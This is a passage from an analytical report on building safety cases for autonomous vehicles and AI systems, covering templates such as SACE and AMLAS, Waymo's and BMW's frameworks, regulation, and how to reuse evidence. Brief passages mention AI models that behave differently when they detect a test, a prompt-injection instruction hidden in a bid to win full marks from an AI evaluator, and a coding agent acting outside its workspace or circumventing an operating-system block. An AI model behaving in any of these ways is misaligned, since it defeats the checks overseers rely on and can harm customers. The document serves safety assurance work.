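| The company detected the failures | The share of deliberately planted failures that the automated judge found |
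| The tested version is the released version | Digital fingerprints of the model and its software, and a log of changes |
| Nobody selected a lucky result | A complete list of test runs, with a stopping rule written down beforehand |

Some of these items, such as the planted failures, are themselves measurements. They measure the test equipment and not the assistant.

Rushby describes a similar arrangement in the aircraft software guideline DO-178C. Engineers must check that the software requirements correctly and completely represent those of the wider system. They must also check that the software requirements are verifiable, which does not establish that they are correct. Rushby interprets this second check as a "confidence claim", meaning that if the requirements are clear enough to verify, reviewers have more reason to trust their conclusion that nothing is missing or wrong.

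Authors can keep such process arguments in separate modules of a safety case and refer to them from the claims they support. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), an "away goal" refers to a claim developed elsewhere. This keeps the main argument readable, but Rushby warned in 2015 that those who develop a claim and those who cite it must understand it in the same way, and that GSN tools did not check this. For example, one team might show that the test set represents "city driving", by which they mean daytime driving, and another might cite that claim for a service that runs until midnight.

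Process evidence helps least where a model might behave differently under test. A change log can prove that the developer released the model it tested, but not that the model failed to detect that it was being tested. The developer could remove obvious clues from its tests and compare the results with samples of real use. It could also use controls that limit the damage whatever the model does. These measures all require work on the particular system, and none would let the developer treat a million trials without a failure as a million independent observations of real use.

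### A rule that asks for both

Regulators of automated driving already require more than tests. The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, sets performance requirements and tests. Because automated driving systems are so complex, it also requires manufacturers to supply documentation showing that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk and to operate a safety management system. This system is the set of procedures and responsibilities a company uses to manage safety, so an audit of it produces process evidence.

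A vehicle forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) followed with a wider set of rules in June 2026. The rules cover vehicles that perform the whole driving task within a defined operational design domain, including cars that may ask a driver to take over. When the draft was nearly complete, a co-chair of the working group said it relied more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

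Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of the January draft, says the manufacturer must run a safety management system from development to the end of the vehicle's life, with independent internal and external audits. The manufacturer must also write a safety case with evidence from simulation, test tracks and public roads. The authority assesses whether the simulation and other test environments are suitable, and can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests. After launch, the manufacturer must monitor the vehicles and investigate and report safety-relevant events. UN News (2026) confirms that the adopted rules include audited safety management and credibility criteria for test environments.

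The credibility criteria are the closest these rules come to an argument about *b*, because a clean record in a simulator is not evidence of safety in dangerous situations the simulator cannot reproduce. Monitoring can reveal differences between the tests and driving on public roads, but only after the public has been exposed to the risk.

The January draft had no numerical performance requirements. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), manufacturers must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Suppose such drivers had one fatal crash in every 100 million miles. To show statistically that its system had a lower rate, using road driving alone, a manufacturer would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash. A hundred test cars that each covered 50,000 miles a year would take 60 years.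 The manufacturer will have to combine road data with simulation and analysis, and the authority will have to judge whether the combined evidence is good enough.

UNECE's forum approved the rules in two legal forms, because countries belong to different vehicle agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, whose members include Japan and the EU countries, the rules are a UN Regulation. Members that apply the regulation recognise each other's vehicle approvals under it. The regulation was not yet in force in early October 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force when that period ends, around the end of January 2027.

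On 24 June 2026, China, the EU, Japan, the United States and others voted to establish the parallel Global Technical Regulation under a 1998 agreement (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). It does not bind drivers or manufacturers directly, because each country decides whether and how to put it into national law. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own regulations. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not.

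The value of audit reports and a safety case as evidence depends partly on whether an outsider must review them. Under the UN Regulation, an approval authority reviews the safety case before the vehicle goes on sale. A manufacturer in a country without such a review could prepare the same reports and safety case voluntarily, but no outsider would have to read them before the vehicle carried passengers.

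## Templates that turn a general method into a specific case

A manufacturer can start its safety case from a template, which safety engineers also call a pattern, and fill in the blanks. Two methods from the University of York specify which development activity supplies the material for each blank. SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) covers a whole system, such as a delivery robot, and AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) covers a machine learning component inside it.

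### How a template works

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) puts a claim with a blank at the top of its argument: "{Autonomous System (AS)} is sufficiently safe throughout its entire operational life". The developer replaces the words in curly brackets with the system's name, and fills two further blanks with a description of the system and a definition of "sufficiently safe".

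The next level makes the same two claims for every user, that the system is sufficiently safe inside its defined operating context and that it remains so outside it. A developer who has thought only about normal operation will therefore have no support for the second claim. Having to support it would have helped with the lorries described by Loba and colleagues, which might recognise heavy snow and keep driving. SACE has separate activities for recognising the boundary of the operating context, for crossing it, and for showing that the system then carries out its minimum risk strategy.

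Other parts of the template grow with the system. The developer writes one claim for each safety requirement, so a robot with 40 requirements has 40 claims of the same form. To support each claim, the developer can cite evidence at the current level of design, apply the same argument again at the next, more detailed level, or do both. Black squares in the diagram mark places that need a separate argument for confidence, for example that the list of hazards is complete.

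A template also has conditions of use, which someone who copies only the diagrams could easily miss. Hawkins and colleagues assume that the company already runs an ordinary system safety process and that someone has defined "sufficiently safe". SACE covers work before deployment on a single autonomous system, and leaves out groups of systems that collaborate. AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, has narrower conditions. According to *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), it is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they go into use, such as image classifiers, and not for large language models.

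### From an activity to a completed claim

SACE has eight stages, and the developer completes each one by filling in a template. The table shows the first stage, which covers the operating context, for an office delivery robot, a recurring example in the guidance.

| Activity | Material | Use in the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Define what the robot does by itself | A description: it carries small packages, but people load them | Context for the claims about where the robot can work safely |
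| Define and validate the operational domain model | A list of relevant features, such as walls and doors, and a validation report | Supports the claims that the list is complete and detailed enough |
| Define and validate the operating scenarios | Scenarios, such as a robot and a person approaching the same corner, and a validation report | Supports the claim that the developer has identified all relevant scenarios |
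| Fill in the template | The finished argument | Supports the claim that the operating context correctly defines where the robot can work safely |

One claim in this template is that the domain model specifies "{element}" to an appropriate level of detail. For the robot, the developer might fill in the blank with "doors". But a lidar sensor may fail to detect a translucent door, so Hawkins and colleagues advise specifying the material as well. The template's only evidence for this claim is the domain model itself. A reviewer can check whether the model mentions materials, but needs to know something about lidar to judge whether that is enough detail.

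The makers of the city shuttle would have had to claim that their model included every feature that might affect safe driving. The claim would have been false because the model left out darkness, but a reviewer would at least have had a specific sentence to dispute.

A published example shows how SACE deals with safety requirements. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, describe a satellite that takes images of a region, detects wildfires with a neural network and alerts a ground station. The developers identified two hazards: the emergency services might miss a fire, or they might send crews to a fire that does not exist. From these they derived four requirements for the alert system:

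- It must locate an active wildfire to within 200 metres.
- It must inform the emergency services within three hours of the start of the fire.
- It must identify 95% of the active wildfires that the satellite's instrument captures in the area of interest.
- It must not raise more false alarms than an existing alert service, which averages 52 a month.

These requirements become the context for the design part of the SACE argument, and the developer fills in one claim for each. For the third requirement, the claim is that the system's design addresses the need to identify 95% of the wildfires the instrument captures. This claim still needs support. Habli and colleagues take the example from an earlier paper and reproduce it only as far as the requirements, without evidence that the system meets them.

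A reviewer can already check these requirements against the hazard, which is that the emergency services miss a fire. The 95% requirement covers only fires the instrument captures, so if cloud hides a third of fires, the system could meet it and still miss more than a third of all fires. Meeting the three-hour limit depends on how often a satellite passes overhead, which a better neural network cannot change. SACE provides for a separate argument that the requirements are sufficient, and these points belong there.

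The developer would use AMLAS for the neural network itself. Its six stages cover the scope of the assurance work, the component's requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the deployment. Developers move back and forth between these stages. For example, if verification shows that the network violates a requirement under some conditions, they may revise the robustness requirements and collect more data. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians, the full process results in 34 pieces of safety evidence.

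A safety case can require a lot of material even with ready-made templates. Sivakumar (2024), in *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, reports that the whole braking project took about two years. Her own safety case covers a small self-driving car at a four-way junction. She applied only the AMLAS stages on scope, requirements and deployment, and modified their templates to suit the car. A developer who used only these stages to justify a release would have to explain what replaced the stages on data, training and verification.

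### Four other designs

SACE and AMLAS follow the development of a product. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) also covers the company that makes it. Wagner and Carlan work at Edge Case Research, which advises makers of autonomous vehicles. The framework's top claim is that the automated driver is safe enough for its operational design domain. Three claims support it: the company has a sound safety culture ("Live It Right"), rigorous engineering has made the technology safe by design ("Engineer It Right"), and the company operates the vehicles safely and deals with hazards that appear on the road ("Operate It Right").

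Wagner and Carlan published the first nine levels of this argument because they think safety should be a condition of deployment, not a competitive advantage. They withheld their templates for the evidence documents. A company first adapts the framework to its own technology, standards and risk criteria, then applies the adapted version to particular vehicles.

The published levels focus on processes because anything more specific would depend on the company and the vehicle. Differences in quality between vehicles should therefore appear in the evidence below those levels. Wagner and Carlan use fault trees, which show how combinations of causes lead to a hazard, and assign each cause a share of the acceptable risk. They then compare these figures with safety performance indicators from testing and operation. They require the indicators because an audit can confirm that a company has operating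 rules in place but cannot measure how the vehicle behaves. In 2024 they still planned to apply the framework to particular uses and to add cybersecurity.

The BIG argument (for Balanced, Integrated and Grounded) combines several York templates. At the top, the developer argues that the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed among everyone affected. One supporting claim is that no group bears risk without any benefit. The argument for the system, based on SACE, comes below that. At the bottom, the developer uses AMLAS for a model trained for one purpose, or argues from capability tests, independent audits and red teaming for a general-purpose model. A developer who builds a specialised model on top of a general-purpose one can connect the two arguments.

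Habli and colleagues designed this structure partly in response to the literature on frontier AI, which examines dangerous capabilities without a specific setting. A model that explains how to make a pathogen causes harm only if someone with the intention and resources uses the explanation. Safeguards may therefore belong in the software around the model as well as in the model. Templates for the general-purpose branch were only beginning to appear in 2025, so it had the least earlier work to draw on.

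*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a library of safety case parts in Claims-Arguments-Evidence form. The library is derived from 112 studies, and its types of parts can overlap.

| Part | Types in the library |
|---|---|
| Claim | The system is safe, outright or compared with another; it is safe within stated limits; it is safe because its abilities are limited |
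| Argument | Several layers of protection; comparison; estimated risk; causes found and removed; limited capability; compliance with a standard or guideline |
| Evidence | Tests and user studies; benchmarks; risk models; expert judgement; formal verification; operating data; analysis of the model's inner workings |

Lee and colleagues combine the parts into four patterns for common difficulties with AI: developers discover hazards only through testing, nobody knows the correct answers, the system keeps changing, or the system must meet several numerical thresholds. In the 112 studies, they found that comparisons often lacked a well-defined baseline, many authors gave no criteria for the quality of their evidence, and at most a tenth of the studies connected claims to monitoring and decisions after launch. They therefore want every completed template to include the comparator or threshold,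 the quality criteria for the evidence, and the changes that would require a new check.

Assurance 2.0, the method behind the review of DeepMind's case, has a smaller reusable unit, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a "theory". A theory explains why a certain kind of evidence supports a certain kind of claim and under what conditions, and it comes with a generic piece of argument. Experts can examine the theory in depth once, so that reviewers of later cases can concentrate on whether its conditions hold. The calculation for clean trials could become a theory that includes the formula, the conditions that the trials are independent and represent real use, and known reasons for doubt, such as a model that recognises tests. Whoever writes a new case would supply the number of trials and the evidence for the conditions.

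### The tender evaluator

Lee and colleagues tried their library on a pilot system for evaluating bids for government contracts. Normally, two people score each bid independently against set criteria and settle any differences by discussion or with a third person. In the pilot, an AI system based on OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced one of them. It received the bid and the scoring rules but was not trained on past decisions, because that might have inflated its apparent agreement with human reviewers.

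Because nobody knows the "correct" score for a bid, Lee and colleagues chose the pattern for systems without correct answers. They claimed that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. To support this, they prepared 200 synthetic tenders from historical scoring rules and had them assessed by pairs of people and by pairs made up of a person and the AI system. The inconsistency between reviewers averaged 3.0% for the human pairs and 2.8% for the mixed pairs, both below the 5% limit set in advance. They concluded that the AI-based process can be safely adopted, with continued monitoring.

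The result supports only the narrower claim that, on these synthetic tenders, the AI system and a person agreed about as well as two people did. Both could still choose the wrong supplier, for example if they both overrate polished writing. Lee and colleagues say they also measured fairness and the quality of the justifications, but they give figures only for inconsistency. Their definition of risk also includes security and privacy, for which they report no results.

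The role of the 5% limit is also unclear. In one place, Lee and colleagues compare it with the inconsistency rate of 2.8%, in which case meeting the limit doesn't show whether the new process is as good as the old one. In another, they treat it as a limit on the difference between the two processes, which was −0.2 percentage points. A person and an AI system together could then have an inconsistency rate of 8%, more than two and a half times the human rate, and still pass.

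A test on 200 tenders could also miss rare errors. Even if none of the tenders had led to a serious misjudgement, the test would have ruled out only rates above about 1.5% at 95% confidence. Synthetic tenders may also omit things that real bidders would try. For example, a bidder could hide an instruction in a document telling the AI system to award full marks, which would not work on a human reviewer. Lee and colleagues mention such attacks, known as prompt injection, in their general discussion but report no test of the tender system against them.

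Comparing the case study with its pattern reveals some of these gaps. The pattern calls for a reason why the human process is a suitable baseline, and for evidence from adversarial or cooperative exercises, in which people or other AI systems probe for hidden weaknesses. Lee and colleagues report no such exercises, and they leave out the argument for the baseline because government policy already accepts the human process. That policy makes the process legitimate but does not show how often it selects the wrong bid.

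### Benefits and dangers of reuse

Most studies of templates emphasise that they save effort, improve quality and make the work more systematic, according to *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), a paper on cars driven by models that combine vision, language and action. Paterson and colleagues add that reuse spreads good practice. These expectations are reasonable, but they come mainly from people who design templates. To measure the saving, researchers could ask several teams to write a safety case for the same system, some with a template and some without, and have independent reviewers look for errors.

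The idea that templates expose gaps is better supported. DeepMind's case did not define "severe harm" or the limits of the system. SACE has a place for a description of the system and another for the meaning of "sufficiently safe", so had DeepMind used SACE, its team would at least have noticed that they had to write something there. Templates also make safety arguments easier to compare. If two makers of pedestrian detectors both use AMLAS, a regulator can put their arguments about training data side by side. Lee and colleagues point out that without a common structure, two teams may mean different things by a "robustness claim".

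A developer can still fill a template's blanks badly, for example with a name as generic as DeepMind's "AI model X". Templates can also add to the danger of "paper safety", because a completed template looks finished. Language models make templates quicker to complete, but when Sivakumar tested GPT-4, now an old model, its safety cases were similar in meaning to published ones and only moderately accurate.

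Templates can also carry bad reasoning from one project to the next, as some examples in the library show. In one, the premises are that a system follows the company's safety framework and that no system that follows the framework poses unacceptable risks. The conclusion follows, but the second premise is the strongest form of the track record premise, and a developer would need a great deal of evidence for it. Another example is the argument that a new language model is safe because it does at least as well as ChatGPT and Gemini on safety benchmarks. This argument depends on those systems being safe enough for the new model's intended use and on the benchmarks measuring what matters for that use.

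The third example claims that a system cannot cause serious harm, however anyone modifies or uses it, because its training makes it refuse forbidden requests in the tested scenarios. But refusal does not show that a model is incapable of causing harm. A model that refuses to help with an attack may still know how to carry one out, and someone who modifies it may be able to remove the refusal. Lee and colleagues offer the example only to illustrate a type of argument, but a user in a hurry might copy it and change only the system's name.

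A template has no blank for hazards its author did not consider, so these are harder to notice. Suppose a company uses SACE to assess one office robot and then buys twenty. Each can stop safely when it meets an obstacle, but during a fire alarm they might all stop in the same corridor and block the exit. Hawkins and colleagues warn that SACE does not explicitly cover collaborating systems, so a careful user would know to look elsewhere for guidance on them. However, authors can warn only about limits they know of.

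Paterson and colleagues say that inappropriate reuse of safety arguments can have dangerous results. They see explicit templates as a remedy, because engineers have always borrowed from earlier safety cases, and a template at least separates the general argument from the details of the first project. This is a good reason to prefer a template to an old safety case with the names changed, but a less convincing reason to trust the finished argument.

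Another remedy is to include doubts in the template. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), by Bloomfield and others, contains generic templates for defeaters and for confidence in evidence, which developers can use to challenge the other parts of the case. The team looked for defeaters in two workshops with participants from the British defence ministry and outside experts from the United States and Germany. Developers can end up filling in a list of known doubts mechanically, so each project still needs people who are free to add new ones.

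### What each new case has to justify

When a developer fills in a template, its author has already done part of the work, mainly by choosing the claims and the order of the argument. The developer still has to justify:

- That the system meets the template's conditions of use. For AMLAS, this includes checking that the component learned from labelled examples before it went into use.
- That the description of the system and its operational context matches what people will actually use, including the version, the tools and the permissions.
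- Each threshold. The makers of the wildfire system need a reason why missing 5% of the captured fires is acceptable, even if an earlier project used the same figure.
- That the search for hazards was thorough in this setting and went beyond the template's headings.
- Each choice between branches and each deletion.
- That the evidence concerns this version of the system and is strong enough for the claim.
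- That the lower claims, as filled in, are still enough to establish the one above them.

Suppose the maker of the office robot wants to sell it to a hospital. Results showing that the lidar detects doors of a certain material may carry over if the sensor, its software and the doors are the same. The list of scenarios will not carry over, because an office has no beds coming round corners at speed and no patients holding on to drip stands. The hospital may also need stricter limits on collisions, since a bump that bruises an office worker could seriously injure a frail patient. If the maker only replaces "office" with "hospital" in the template's blanks, the safety case will still read correctly, but much of its evidence will be about the office.

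## How the level of abstraction is chosen

Anyone who writes a safety case or a general framework has to choose a level of abstraction, meaning how much detail about a particular system to include. The maker of the office robot could have saved some work by writing broader claims. "The robot stops before it hits a person" makes sense in both an office and a hospital, while a claim about office doors may not. But a broader claim needs broader evidence, and a maker that keeps removing detail ends up with "the robot is safe", which applies to any building but is too vague to help anyone make a decision.

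### Four separate choices

People call a framework "high-level" or "detailed" as if abstraction were a single quantity. It involves at least four choices:

- Domains: the framework may apply to one product, one industry or any AI system.
- Object: it may concern a component, a model, a complete system, or a system together with the people and institutions around it.
- Life cycle: it may cover everything from the first idea to retirement, or only the weeks before a release.
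- Depth of argument: the author may write one step of reasoning before citing evidence, or twenty.

An author can make a method general in one respect and specific in another. AMLAS, the York method for machine learning, applies in many industries but only to one component at a time. The data-based V-model from Ullrich and colleagues has the same stages for a complete driving system and for a single lidar detector, so its life cycle is fixed but the object it applies to can vary.

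Authors who confuse these choices can add detail in the wrong place. For example, if a reviewer had asked DeepMind for "more detail" about Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind might have supplied another test of the language model, when the missing detail was about the tools, monitoring and people around it.

### Three frameworks from automated driving

The German research project VVM set out its method in a position paper, VV Methods (2024). *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) explains how Waymo constructs the safety case for its driverless taxis. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes how BMW developed and released its Personal Pilot L3, which drives by itself in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The driver may look away but must take over when prompted.

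| Choice | VVM | Waymo | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domains | Automated driving in cities, for any manufacturer | One driverless taxi service | One function, for motorway traffic jams |
| Object | The vehicle, starting from what law and society require of it | The whole service, including dispatch and remote assistance | The vehicle, and the sensors and software inside it |
| Life cycle | Mainly development and testing; efficient updates remain future work | Development, approval and operation | From product definition to monitoring on the road |
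| Depth of argument | A template that each project completes | Two subclaims for each criterion, then a table with links to internal evidence | Down to the probability that a single sensor misses a pedestrian |

VVM and Waymo both divide their work into three layers, but only VVM's layers differ in abstraction. VV Methods describes the same behaviour in each layer. The capability layer covers what the vehicle must be able to do, given the law, technical standards, society's expectations and the intended function. In the engineering layer, developers turn this into specifications for the vehicle and its tests. The real-world layer covers what the finished vehicle does in traffic that nobody controls. For example, a car must give way to people on a crossing (capability), so it must detect them at a certain distance and brake in time (engineering). On the road, it may meet a child who steps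 out from behind a van on a wet evening (real world).

The safety argument has to show that there are no gaps between required, specified and actual behaviour. A car can meet its specification and still break the law if engineers translated the law into the specification incorrectly. The city shuttle that could not detect people in the dark had a gap of this kind.

Waymo's layers separate hazards by their origin. Architectural hazards come from the vehicle's design, such as a blind spot caused by a sensor's position. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as passing too close to a cyclist. In-service operational hazards come from running the service, such as an intruder getting into the car. Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap but say they are useful for dividing work among teams. A company could use both these layers, which make it harder to forget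 a whole class of hazard, and VVM's, which make it harder to lose a requirement as it passes from lawyers to programmers.

Any division into layers makes it hard to deal with problems that cross the boundaries between them. For example, when a pothole shakes a camera, the camera recognises objects less reliably, but the road engineer, the camera team and the testers each see only part of the problem. VV Methods proposes a shared record of such "cross-cutting concerns", where teams add the links they know of between their areas.

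### Where the system ends

Waymo's engineers chose to assess the taxi service, not only the software that drives the cars. In 2023 the same software also drove delivery vehicles, but the safety case left those vehicles out because passengers and parcels involve different hazards and support staff. Favarò and colleagues argue that a company that runs a fleet can assess safety thoroughly only at the level of the service.

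This choice affects what Waymo measures. A thousand cars that stop whenever they are unsure could block roads across a city, yet they might look very safe if engineers counted only collisions. Waymo therefore also sets limits on improper stops and on "strandings", after which staff have to retrieve the car, and the limits depend partly on the size of the deployment. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one of twelve criteria for approving a release.

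BMW's engineers worked in the opposite direction, from the vehicle down to its parts. They first listed dangerous behaviours without considering their causes. A late reaction to a car that cuts in is one entry on the list, whether the cause is a programming error, a broken chip or a misread image. They also left rain out at this stage if it made a late reaction more likely without changing its consequences. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* explains that this makes the analysis manageable. The engineers added detail later, first describing a situation in words, then giving ranges for speeds and distances, then replacing the ranges with probability distributions, and finally drawing individual cases from these for simulation.

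At the vehicle level, the framework calculates the risk from a sudden event such as a cut-in as a product:

> Injuries per hour = cut-ins per hour × probability of a late reaction × probability that this causes a collision × probability that the collision causes an injury

Suppose, using invented figures, that another vehicle cuts in front of the automated car once every 100 hours, one late reaction in ten causes a collision, and one collision in 100 causes a severe injury. If the engineers allow at most 10⁻⁸ severe injuries per hour from cut-ins, the system may react late to at most one cut-in in 1,000. The engineers can trace this requirement for the car's behaviour up to the injury limit and down to the sensors.

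BMW's release condition uses the total risk from all hazard scenarios. For each level of injury severity, this total, multiplied by a safety factor greater than one, must be lower than the risk with human drivers. Collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent do not count.

### What a deeper argument gains and assumes

Engineers could in principle skip the components and test only the complete car, but for rare failures this takes far too long. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* illustrates the alternative with a car that has a camera, a lidar and a radar and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 people. After a small statistical correction for the limited data, the estimated miss rates are 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability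 that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about:

> (1 × 2 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 3) / 1,002² ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Engineers who treated the car as a black box would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, 100 times as much data as they need when they look inside the car.

The saving depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently, which is plausible but not certain for sensors that work on different principles. Suppose spray from a lorry blinds two sensors at once in one encounter in 2,000. The car would then fail to brake at least that often, which is about 45 times the calculated rate. There is a 61% chance that 1,000 encounters would include no such case. BMW's framework has a separate analysis for dependent failures, and the paper calls its example simplified. An author who divides a claim about a system into claims about its parts also needs evidence that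 the parts fail independently.

BMW could calculate a total risk partly because it had chosen a narrow domain. The risks of low-speed collisions in traffic jams can all be measured in injuries per hour. Waymo also has to consider intruders, hackers and stranded cars, and Favarò and colleagues say that nobody can yet add up such different risks in a fully quantitative way. VVM has a similar problem, even though it concentrates on traffic. VV Methods lists as an open question how to combine risk estimates from many scenarios into one for the whole operational design domain.

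### A safety case above the individual release

A developer that often changes its system has to decide whether to write a new safety case for each change. Waymo (2020) required a new readiness determination for any software upgrade, major hardware change, significant expansion of the operational design domain, or new mode of operation, such as driving without a safety driver. For example, approval for residential streets with a limit of 25 miles per hour might not be enough for roads with mixed speeds.

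Waymo avoids rewriting everything for each release by separating its safety case from release approval. Its safety framework contains the company's principles, methods and approval structure (Favarò et al., 2025). The safety case argues that if Waymo applies this framework consistently and rigorously, the system will pose no unreasonable risk, both at launch and after later software releases. For each release, the people responsible for the methods write reports on that configuration. The safety case is therefore one level more abstract than the release decision, and much of the version-specific evidence is in the reports.

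This resembles inferring that a product is safe because the process behind it is sound. Waymo has better grounds for that inference than a developer that only follows an industry standard, because it applies the same methods to successive versions of one service and tests each version. However, a badly chosen criterion, such as one that ignores a type of collision, can affect every release until someone notices.

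The twelve criteria give a reviewer both process evidence and product evidence. Six concern only how the car drives, including its predicted collision rate and its behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists. Four cover all three kinds of hazard and depend largely on whether the company has properly carried out activities such as safety analysis and field monitoring. One concerns cybersecurity, and the last concerns the investigation of bugs according to the worst harm they could plausibly cause.

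Favarò and colleagues report that Waymo's criteria have remained reasonably stable because the company defined them abstractly. One criterion compares the predicted number of collisions per million miles, at each level of severity, with a benchmark for human drivers. Waymo could replace its sensors without changing this criterion, and a competitor could adopt it, but either company would need numerical targets before using it to approve a car. The paper leaves out all targets, and one criterion contains the placeholder "X%". Waymo sets or reconfirms the targets internally before each round of evaluation. Favarò and colleagues also warn that the criteria are not sufficient without the company's other processes.

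In an approval, the owners of the methods propose targets and report results, a steering committee of senior managers recommends a decision, and a Safety Board decides. The board also decides how to release the new version, including which weather conditions to allow, how quickly to extend it to the fleet, how many miles the fleet may drive and how to divide those miles among cities. Even if the same rainfall limit applies everywhere, a car in a wet city will come close to it more often. The board needs very concrete information to make these choices, even though the criteria are abstract.

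Under each criterion, Waymo's safety case makes two subclaims, that the criterion is reasonable and that the company has credible evidence of meeting it. A table sets out the argument, with columns for context, evidence, limitations and rejected alternatives. In one method, Waymo compares its software with a model of an unimpaired, attentive human driver in conflicts that other road users start. This comparison does not cover conflicts that the Waymo car starts, and it gives weaker evidence about the most severe collisions, so other methods have to address both. The 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues describes Waymo's method for building a safety case but does not include the safety case itself, so outsiders can judge the case's structure but not most of its evidence.

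### Uncertainty in the model and in the world

Frameworks for AI also differ in whether they separate uncertainty about a learned component from uncertainty about its surroundings. A pedestrian may run into the road from behind a van whether the car uses a neural network or hand-written code. But if a network mistakes a person in a costume for an advertisement, the problem comes from its training. A test report might describe both events as "late reaction to pedestrian".

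BMW's engineers distinguish random variation, such as when pedestrians appear, from lack of knowledge, which they can reduce by collecting data. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* applies most of its statistical methods to both learned and conventional components. It treats machine learning separately only where necessary, as with over-fitting, in which a network performs well on data like its training data but poorly on new data. VV Methods also requires an AI component's connection to function, risk and data to be shown, as for any other component, and describes making AI performance measures comparable with other measures as a challenge.

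Engineers can reasonably ignore the cause when they set the injury budget for a whole car, because a victim's injuries are the same either way. They need the distinction when they choose a remedy or decide what to test again. Better training data might fix the costume error, but a camera can't see through a van however it is trained, so the car has to drive more slowly past parked vehicles. Retraining can bring back the costume error or introduce a new one, while moving to another city mainly changes what comes out from behind the vans.

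### One coding agent at four levels

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that writes software. A customer assigns it a workspace, a folder in which it may change files. The company could make four claims:

1. The company identifies hazards before release.
2. Its agents change nothing outside the assigned workspace.
3. This version, with these tools, changes something outside the workspace in fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions.
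4. In 30,000 test sessions, this version changed nothing outside the workspace.

The claim about identifying hazards concerns the company's process, and an auditor can check it from minutes and hazard lists without seeing the agent. The claim that the agents "change nothing" concerns the product, and it is stricter than the numerical claim below it. If customers run a million sessions a day, a rate just under 1 in 10,000 would allow almost 100 breaches daily, and any one of them would make "change nothing" false. The company should treat "change nothing" as a requirement and decide separately how many breaches it can tolerate. The 30,000 clean sessions support the numerical claim at 95% confidence, if the conditions for the zero-failure calculation hold.

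Three kinds of change affect these claims differently, as the table shows.

| Claim | New model version | New tool, such as access to a cloud account | New user group, such as accountants |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company identifies hazards | Holds only if the company repeats the work | Holds only if it considers what the tool can do | Holds only if it considers how these users work |
| Agents change nothing outside the workspace | The requirement remains, but needs new evidence | "Workspace" needs a new definition | The requirement remains, but needs new evidence |
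| Fewer than 1 in 10,000 sessions | Applies only to the old version | Applies only to the old set of tools | May be false, because the tasks differ |
| None in 30,000 test sessions | Still true of the old version | Still true, but without the new tool | Still true, but of the old users' tasks |

The test record is the only claim that no later change can make false, because it describes the past, but it may suddenly become irrelevant. The general claims at the top can lose their support without needing any edits, which makes the problem harder to notice than an outdated version number.

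### Which claims to reuse

The company can reuse more of its argument if it separates claims that depend on the model from claims that do not. For example, if the customer's operating system blocks writes outside the workspace, the company can add the claim that such writes will be refused whatever the model requests. Most of the evidence for this claim comes from the operating system's settings and tests, so it remains relevant when the company replaces the model. The company should still repeat its attack tests, because a more capable model might find a way around the block. If it relies on the block to prevent breaches, though, it may not need another 30,000 ordinary sessions.

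The new user group hardly affects this claim either, unless accountants tend to switch the block off. The cloud tool is more dangerous because the agent could use it to delete a customer's database without writing to any file on the computer. The customer would lose its data even though the operating system worked exactly as the company claimed. The company therefore has to return to its hazard list, extend the idea of a workspace to cloud accounts and find a way to restrict access there.

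VV Methods warns that repeating all safety work after every update would make automated vehicles uneconomic. It wants developers to renew only the evidence affected by a change, such as revised traffic rules or new kinds of vehicle. Identifying this evidence would require a complete formal description of the operational design domain. The project regards this approach as a step towards practical use and has not shown it working on a fleet. Waymo already reuses evidence less formally. According to Favarò and colleagues, it combines tests of the new configuration with driving data from earlier approved configurations, where that data is still relevant to the system's behaviour. How much the company relies on each source may depend on how much has changed.

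The coding company has a strong financial motive to reuse evidence, because running the full set of 30,000 sessions for every weekly release would take about 1.6 million sessions a year. But retraining can change behaviour unintentionally, so engineers cannot tell from a description of the update which results still apply. They can start with a smaller set of sessions to look for large differences. To claim fewer than 1 in 10,000 for the new version, they still need either all 30,000 sessions or a separate reason, such as the operating system's block.

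### Criteria for choosing a level

The example suggests five criteria. A claim is transferable if other products or companies can use it, and stable if it remains valid when this product changes. It is relevant if the release decision could depend on whether it is true. It is traceable if a reader can follow it to specific evidence. The fifth criterion is how long a competent person needs to check the claim.

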